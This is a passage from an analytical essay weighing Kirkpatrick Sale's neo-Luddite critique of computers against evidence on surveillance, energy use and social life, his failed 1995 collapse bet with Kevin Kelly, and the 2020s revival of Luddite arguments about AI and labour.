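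This was a missed opportunity, because surveillance fits his argument about institutions better than jobs do. A government could always tap one person's telephone, but it could not keep a record of nearly everyone's calls until computers could store and search them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The role of computers in that is clear even without a general theory of industrialism. Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015, which fits less well with Sale's view that reform was ineffectual.

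Employers have widely adopted monitoring. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States 90 per cent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures overstate surveillance in the usual sense, because they include software that only draws up shift rotas.

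The measured effects of electronic monitoring on workers are small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Its correlation with performance was −0.01, effectively zero. Many employers seem to be annoying their staff without improving performance, which fits poorly with Sale's assumption that computers make institutions more efficient at getting what they want.

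### Energy and materials

On the environment, Kelly replied that computers can do the same work with less material. After The Sun printed Sale's interview, a reader who ran a mail-order plant business gave a good example. The business's annual catalogue consumed ten big softwood trees, and a website gave customers the same information without paper.

In Elon University's record of the exchange, Sale answered Kelly by asking what people would use the computer for. He expected them to use it for "the dominance and exploitation of nature for our benefit". Both men can be right, because Kelly is talking about the material each task requires and Sale about the total an economy consumes. If a task becomes cheaper and people do ten times as much of it, consumption can rise even though each task is cleaner.

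Data centres' electricity use is rising quickly. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The agency now projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Grid connections and equipment are already in short supply, so construction may well fall behind the projection.

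The buildings also take a lot of material. Lichtenberg describes companies pouring money into concrete, steel and switchgear, with worldwide capital spending on AI above $1 trillion in 2026. Sale had told Kupfer that "post-industrial" was a misleading word, because an industry that uses computers is still an industry. He has done better than Kelly on this point, since a trillion dollars of construction and hardware is hard to reconcile with the idea of a nearly weightless information economy.

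It doesn't follow that computers are a leading cause of environmental damage. Data centres still use under 2 per cent of the world's electricity. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) includes the decision of William Patrick, the editor who judged Kelly's bet with Sale. Patrick thought environmental problems had far more to do with older industrial technology than with information technology, which he called possibly the only hope of a solution. He gave his decision in 2020, before the AI boom, but cars, power stations and farms still do far more damage than data centres.

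Sale could reply that he worried less about the electricity computers use than about the damage they help other industries do. Overfishing, which he mentioned to Chepesiuk as something technology had made possible, is a better example of this than a data centre. A trawler that finds fish electronically can empty a sea with very little computing power. But the same kind of equipment lets governments track trawlers and lets grid operators run on wind and sunshine. Settling the matter would require adding up the effects in both directions, industry by industry, which neither Sale nor Kelly attempted. Mokyr accepted that people who use new techniques often don't pay the full environmental costs, which suggests charging for the damage, though a charge would not settle which machines people should keep.

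### Neighbours and screens

Sale told Chepesiuk that people who stare at screens for hours are cut off from the real world, and he repeated the phrase "interactive autism". The phrase is unkind to autistic people, many of whom have found company online, and it adds nothing to his argument. He made two separate claims. The first was that online contact takes time away from the meeting hall, the church and the pub. The second was that it is a different kind of contact, because neighbours have different interests and beliefs and must work out their differences, whereas members of a "virtual community" don't have to.

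Early research seemed to support him. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson, Lundmark and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one or two years online. People who used the internet more talked less with their families, their social circles shrank slightly, and they became lonelier and more depressed. But the study had no control group, and most of the harmful effects had disappeared when some of the same researchers went back to the participants for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). In a new sample, the effects were generally good, especially for outgoing people and those who already had plenty of support.

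In an experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Participants spent some of it with friends and family, as Sale would have predicted, and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but participants also knew less about the news.

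The fall in polarisation is the more interesting result for Sale, because it bears on his idea that people learn to live with disagreement face to face. But Facebook is only one product, and email or video calls might have different effects. The experiment may also understate the harm, because a person who leaves Facebook for a month still lives among people who use it, and the local pub is no busier than before. Sale's claim was about whole communities, which an experiment that randomises individuals can't really test.

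His picture of the past is also doubtful. Mokyr pointed to Lynne Kiesling's research on the Lancashire cotton workers of the 1860s, who after half a century of factories still did all they could to support relatives and neighbours in hard times. Screens have probably displaced some meetings between neighbours, but the evidence doesn't support anything like the social disintegration in Sale's footnote.

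### The charge of inconsistency

Interviewers often ignored these arguments and asked Sale what he owned. He wrote on a typewriter and refused a computer, but he used a car and electricity, and computers helped to produce his books. In *Die, Computer, Die!*, a July 1995 article in *New York* magazine, Ickes asked why a man who called the Brooklyn Bridge a needless technology had a telephone answering machine. Sale growled that an answer "won't really get us anywhere". He said his subject was computerised systems imposed on people without their assent.

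Sale was more patient with Chepesiuk. He said he made compromises all the time, that picking up a telephone connected him to a computer, and that he had to use the technology as long as he wanted to get his message out. When Kelly warned him that Luddites would be left behind, he cited the Amish, who accept some machines and refuse others depending on how the machines affect family and community. By that standard, owning a car isn't hypocritical in itself. But Sale never explained why a car passed the test, and Mander, whose view he had adopted, thought no automobile could be good.

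Glendinning (2012), in *interview with a luddite*, recalls that every interviewer ended by asking whether she owned a computer. She could proudly say no until 2002, when an acquaintance brought her a second-hand laptop. She also describes a play that she, Sale and Stephanie Mills improvised for a conference in New York. Glendinning played a modern Luddite who consults a psychiatrist because publishers now insist that she submit her work from a computer. Sale, in a black cape, played a Luddite of 1811 and smashed the computer. The play makes a reasonable case for compromise, since a writer who refuses the publishers' terms won't get published and won't make publishers give up their computers.

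The inconsistency does little damage to the charges about jobs, surveillance or the environment, because a critic's owning an answering machine does not change, for example, how much electricity a data centre uses. Mokyr added that Sale and his colleagues had not personally suffered from technology and that some had done well out of it. That is a reason to ask whether they speak for displaced workers, but they can still be right about what technology does to those workers.

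The compromise raises a problem for Sale's claim, in his chapter, that every use of a technology, above all the computer, embeds the values of industrial society deeper in the user, "however wary or self-conscious" that user may be. He worried for this reason that neo-Luddites were fighting fire with fire. Yet the editor John Davis used email and a laser printer to spread the view that technology is inherently evil, and Glendinning was still attacking technological society after ten years with a laptop. Sale had used telephones and cars for decades without coming to admire speed or efficiency. If wary users can keep their values, technology influences them less than he thought.

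## The forecast of collapse, the bet and the return of Luddite politics, 1995–2026

Sale ended *Rebels Against the Future* by forecasting that industrial civilisation would collapse from its own excesses "within not more than a few decades" if resistance did not bring it down. In a passage he later reprinted in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), he argued that the second Industrial Revolution had caused too much social decay and environmental destruction for societies or ecosystems to bear for much longer.

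Sale's politics depended on his forecast that industrial civilization would collapse. If states always defend industrialism, and both revolt and reform fail, it is hard to see how industrialism could end unless it destroys itself. "My optimism is based on the certainty that this civilization will collapse," he told Kelly in 1995, in the interview that Elon University excerpts. He hoped the survivors would live in small, tribal groups, according to Steven Levy's 2021 *Wired* article, quoted in Slashdot's *A 25-Year-Old Bet Comes Due*.

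### The terms of the bet

Kelly pressed Sale to say when the collapse would come. Sale had never thought about a date. He blurted out 2020, he recalled in CounterPunch, because it had a "nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed far away. He also improvised three measures of collapse:

1. **Economic collapse.** The dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, and the dislocation would be many times worse than in the Depression.
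2. **Revolt of the poor.** The poorest fifth of society would no longer let alcohol, television and drugs buy them off, and would rebel. Poor nations would rise against rich ones, by military or other means.
3. **Environmental catastrophe.** Australia would become unlivable because of the ozone hole, and Africa south of the Sahara because of new diseases that deforestation had uncovered.

Sale then loosened the third measure to environmental catastrophes "on a significant scale". Kelly first summarised it as "continent-wide" disasters that would kill people and cause great migrations, but he used the looser version in the wager. He bet $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", namely the failure of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and environmental disasters "of some significant size". William Patrick, who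 had edited books by both men, held the cheques.

Karpf notes in *The Two Bets* that Kelly had long admired an earlier wager. In 1980 Julian Simon, a business professor, bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, and he won $576.07. That bet could be settled by looking up metal prices, but Kelly's depended on whether the world was close to a convergence, which nobody could look up. Karpf says Kelly's bet had "the texture of a dare".

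The stakes were also badly chosen. Sale could win only if the dollar was worthless, so his prize would have been worthless too, and Kelly risked almost nothing. Sale reasoned at the time that nobody would collect if he was right and that $1,000 wouldn't be worth much by 2020 if he was wrong, though it was then about all the money in his account.

### Patrick's ruling

In November 2019, before the deadline, Sale admitted in CounterPunch that the collapse had not come, but he began assembling evidence for it, listing record temperatures, 65 countries at war, nearly 300 million migrants and $247 trillion of global debt. Much of this evidence is weak. Most migrants move for work or family, and a large debt is a reason to worry about currencies rather than a sign that they have failed. Sale (2020) set out the case at greater length in *The Collapse of 2020*, a 57-page book published that January.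 By then he may already have been giving himself more time. Mises Institute's *Will Kirkpatrick Sale’s Collapse of 2020 Come True?*, a sympathetic review, reports that he "now puts the doomsday year at 2030".

Patrick gave his decision on 31 December 2020, and Kelly published it with his own defence. Patrick scored the bet round by round.

The judge thought the economy was an easy round to decide and gave it to Kelly. Unemployment was a problem but nowhere near a crisis, the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000, and the leading currencies were steady. The mark had disappeared, but only because Germany had adopted the euro.

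Patrick decided the environmental question in Sale's favour. He cited fires, floods and rising seas that drove people from their homes, melting ice, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record. He found it hard to dispute that the world was at least "close to" a global environmental disaster. Kelly had argued that most of the world's people were only mildly affected, and that it was a weird disaster if its victims didn't notice it. He thought Covid-19 was Sale's strongest evidence, because it had harmed almost everyone and could count as nature's response to crowded cities. But scientists had produced vaccines in under a year, which he took as a sign that civilisation was working. He called Sale's environmental prediction half-true.

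That seems fair, and the looser wording saved the forecast. Australia and Africa were both still habitable. The ozone example failed because governments had agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover. Karpf argues in defence of pessimists that an alarm was not false if people raised it, governments acted and the threat receded. But the treaty is awkward for Sale, because it was a reform and he had said that reform was ineffectual.

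Patrick found the conflict round the hardest to judge. He weighed economic growth in China and India against terrorism, the long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, the blue-collar anger that had helped Donald Trump, and the protests and riots over police abuses. He called it a toss-up with an edge to Sale. This was generous to Sale, who had predicted that the poorest fifth would rebel and that poor nations would rise against rich ones. Patrick's examples show a lot of anger but very little rebellion of either kind. Kelly argued more convincingly that the gap between rich and poor had widened while the poor had mostly become less poor, and that poor countries now had more to lose from a war with their customers.

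Sale won one round, narrowly led in another and lost the third badly. Patrick took "convergence" to mean that all three disasters had to happen, so he awarded the bet to Kelly, calling the result "a squeaker".

### "Not even close" and "convergence"

Sale can't win with only two of the three disasters, because the bet requires a "convergence," but Kelly loses if the world merely gets near that convergence, because his side of the bet is "not even close." Patrick applied the two phrases at different stages. He first asked whether the world was close to each disaster, then required all three.

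Patrick could instead have asked whether two disasters out of three are close to a convergence, and a reasonable judge might say they are. Sale could then have won on Patrick's own scoring of the conflict round. But if that round should have gone to Kelly, Sale had only one disaster out of three, which isn't close to a convergence.

Kelly admitted afterwards that "close" was a poor word for a bet and "100% arbitrary". The word causes trouble in his own defence, where he begins by saying that the world has not ended, "although it might be close". Later he writes, "I would say it does look close to what he describes", presumably leaving out a "not" by mistake.

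Karpf prefers to judge the bet more charitably, by whether the world moved towards Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism. He thinks it moved towards Sale's, with more inequality, more instability and worse environmental disasters. That may be a more interesting question, but Sale and Kelly didn't bet on it, and the major currencies had not moved towards collapse.

### The refusal and the second offer

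Sale rejected the ruling. "I cannot accept that I lost," he wrote in a message quoted on Slashdot from Levy's article. He argued that the trajectory of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction. He said the collapse was not like a building falling down but "like a slow avalanche that destroys and kills everything in its path".

The image suits climate change quite well, but not the measures Sale gave in 1995, since people would notice if their money became worthless. It also means there is no date on which anyone could say he was wrong. Kelly warned him that history would remember a man who did not honour his word, and Levy commented that Sale did not believe there would be a history.

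Kelly then offered double or nothing, a $2,000 bet that in another 25 years the world would not be "anywhere near collapse", which repeats the vagueness he had just regretted. He also predicted, more specifically, that by 2045 poverty and wars between nations would be rare, most people would have a middle-class life, and renewables would supply most energy. Sale did not take the offer. According to Karpf, Sale conceded the original bet about a year later and agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, Kelly's organisation for long-term thinking.

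### What the bet tested

Losing the bet counts against Sale's timetable, though the 2020 date was a guess. "A few decades" from 1995 could mean 2025 or even 2035, so the forecast in his book had not quite expired in 2020, but it has much less time left now.

The bet also could not test forecasts of a slower decline. Ecosophia's *The Last Years of Progress* argues that Sale was right to doubt endless growth but wrong to infer that industrial society would soon crash. In the main projection of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources, industrial output falls more steeply than it rose but is still higher in 2050 than it was in 1950. The essay is less convincing when it claims that the decline is already plain to see. It likens infant mortality in the United States to Indonesia's, which is about three times as high.

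The same essay complains that such bets only ever test the pessimist's predictions. If Sale had made Kelly bet that there would be a commercial fusion plant and 500 people living in space by 2020, Kelly would have lost. This is a fair complaint about *Wired*, but a failed prediction of space colonies doesn't make collapse any more likely.

None of the three measures is about computers, so the bet's result has almost no bearing on Sale's charges against them. Employers can use software to watch their staff, and displaced workers can fail to recover their old wages, while the dollar remains sound. If the pandemic had destroyed the dollar, that would not have shown that computers were to blame. The loss does more damage to his politics, because he had counted on collapse to end industrialism, which he thought people could not do themselves. Without a collapse, he has no account of how industrialism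 would end.

### The Luddites in the argument about AI

The Luddites became a subject of public debate again in the 2020s, with no visible contribution from Sale. The main book is *Blood in the Machine* (2023) by Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, who compares the textile workers' revolt with the position of Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse staff. In National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, Merchant says the Luddites were protesting against factory owners' use of technology to erode wages and working conditions.

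The Hollywood strikes of 2023 fitted this account well. An interview published by the Rochester Institute of Technology explains that writers feared AI could cut their pay even if it wrote badly. Studios wanted the right to have AI write scripts. Everyone knew the scripts would be bad and that writers would have to repair them, but the studios could then pay the lower fee for a rewrite instead of the fee for an original script. The contract that ended the writers' strike allowed AI but stopped studios from using its output to reduce a writer's pay or credit in this way.

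The label has since reached the Senate, where politicians mostly try to avoid it. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". *The Washington Post* replied that a ban "would make the Luddites look good", and Sanders said he was not a Luddite. Salon reports that Senator Chris Murphy also said he was not a Luddite, in a May 2026 speech that urged graduates to resist efficiency. Murphy's complaint about an economy that rewards efficiency above everything is close to Sale's second lesson, though nothing suggests he took it from Sale.

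Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, argues that there is no shame in being called a Luddite. He is the executive editor of *The Nation*, which printed Sale's seven lessons, but he doesn't mention Sale. He relies on Merchant and on older historians, chiefly E. P. Thompson, Dorothy Thompson and Eric Hobsbawm. Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Nichols sees the Luddites as a labour movement of skilled workers who had petitioned for better wages and protections before they broke anything. He thinks breaking machines has little relevance now.

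He also cites polls in which 77 per cent of Americans see AI as a possible threat to humanity and 79 per cent don't trust companies to use it responsibly, and he hopes these people could become a mass movement. But people can distrust a company without being close to joining a movement against it. Sale made the same leap in 1995, when he counted everyone with a grievance against a machine as a potential neo-Luddite.

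Sale and the newer writers differ first about who is harmed. Nichols lists bank clerks, delivery drivers, actors, autoworkers and nurses. Sale cared about displaced workers too, but he gave the living world at least as much weight. In later writing, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review*, he went much further and reached a conclusion of little use to a trade union. The thought that people he loved might not survive saddened him, but given what humanity had done, he felt that its disappearance would be "ultimately for the betterment of Gaea".

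They also disagree about whether to blame the machine or its owner. Merchant blames the owner. Delton, who teaches at Skidmore College, finds the same view in his book and in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which she reviews together in *What Now, Humanist?*, but she isn't persuaded. She asks, "What if the problem is the technology", as some of the people who build AI seem to believe, and why a union or a democratic collective would control it any better than a company. Her objection is very close to Sale's argument about a nuclear plant run by saints, although she doesn't mention him either. The moratorium falls between the two views, because Sanders objects to an unregulated race between companies but his proposal would stop construction whoever the owner was.

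Sale, Merchant and Sanders differ most in their demands. Merchant looks to unions and Sanders to the federal government. Sale told Turner (2007), in *Apostle of Catastrophe*, that he had "always been opposed to governments", and he trusted small communities and a shared philosophy instead. Gorman had objected in 1995 that this approach ignored the evidence in Sale's own book, where the successful campaigns in France and India depended on mass protest.

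Delton is as pessimistic about unions as Sale was about reform. She points out that American unions are weaker than at any time since Congress guaranteed their rights in 1935, and asks which political coalition could deliver the newer writers' programme. The Hollywood screenwriters' contract is a partial answer, because their union won real limits on the use of AI. But the contract did not protect the number of jobs, and Nichols himself cites later reports of heavy job losses in Hollywood.

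### Which reading fits 1811

The historical evidence mostly favours the labour reading. Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, describes the Luddites as skilled artisans facing machines that less skilled workers could operate. He says in Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that they were "totally fine with machines" and attacked manufacturers who used them in "a fraudulent and deceitful manner" to get around standard labour practices.

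In *Against Technology*, Jones explains how the other reading arose. He traces how an anonymous collective movement came to stand for a personal conviction about technology, and how angry textile workers became romantic symbols of the simple life. *Against Technology*, a review of the book in Physics Today, observes that neo-Luddites usually have ideological motives and are seldom just protecting their jobs. Sale fits this description. He knew that the Luddites used machines themselves, but he still turned their revolt into a judgement on industrial civilisation. However, McKusick (2007) credits Jones with showing continuities in belief between the Luddites and neo-Luddites as well as essential differences.

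The newer writers simplify the Luddites too. Nichols describes employers forcing workers out of their homes and into factories. This happened in much of the textile trade, but not to the Nottingham stocking knitters who began the revolt. They went on working in homes and small workshops for decades. They objected to shoddy goods, low pay and untrained labour, and a better employer could have resolved these complaints without giving up the knitting frames.

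The grievance of the Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, is harder to blame on bad owners. Even a kind master who installed a shearing frame would need fewer croppers, so they wanted the frames taken down. Sale argues that some machines do harm no matter who owns them, and on this point his reading is better than Merchant's.

The same distinction applies to AI. A studio that uses a chatbot to pay writers less resembles a Nottingham hosier, and a contract can deal with that. But Nichols also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who describes AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". AI of that kind is much more like a shearing frame. One reply comes from the labour tradition. Nichols cites William King, who wrote in 1829 that a worker whose machine produces as much as a thousand men ought to enjoy what a thousand men produce. Shared ownership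 on those terms would have kept the croppers fed without saving their trade.
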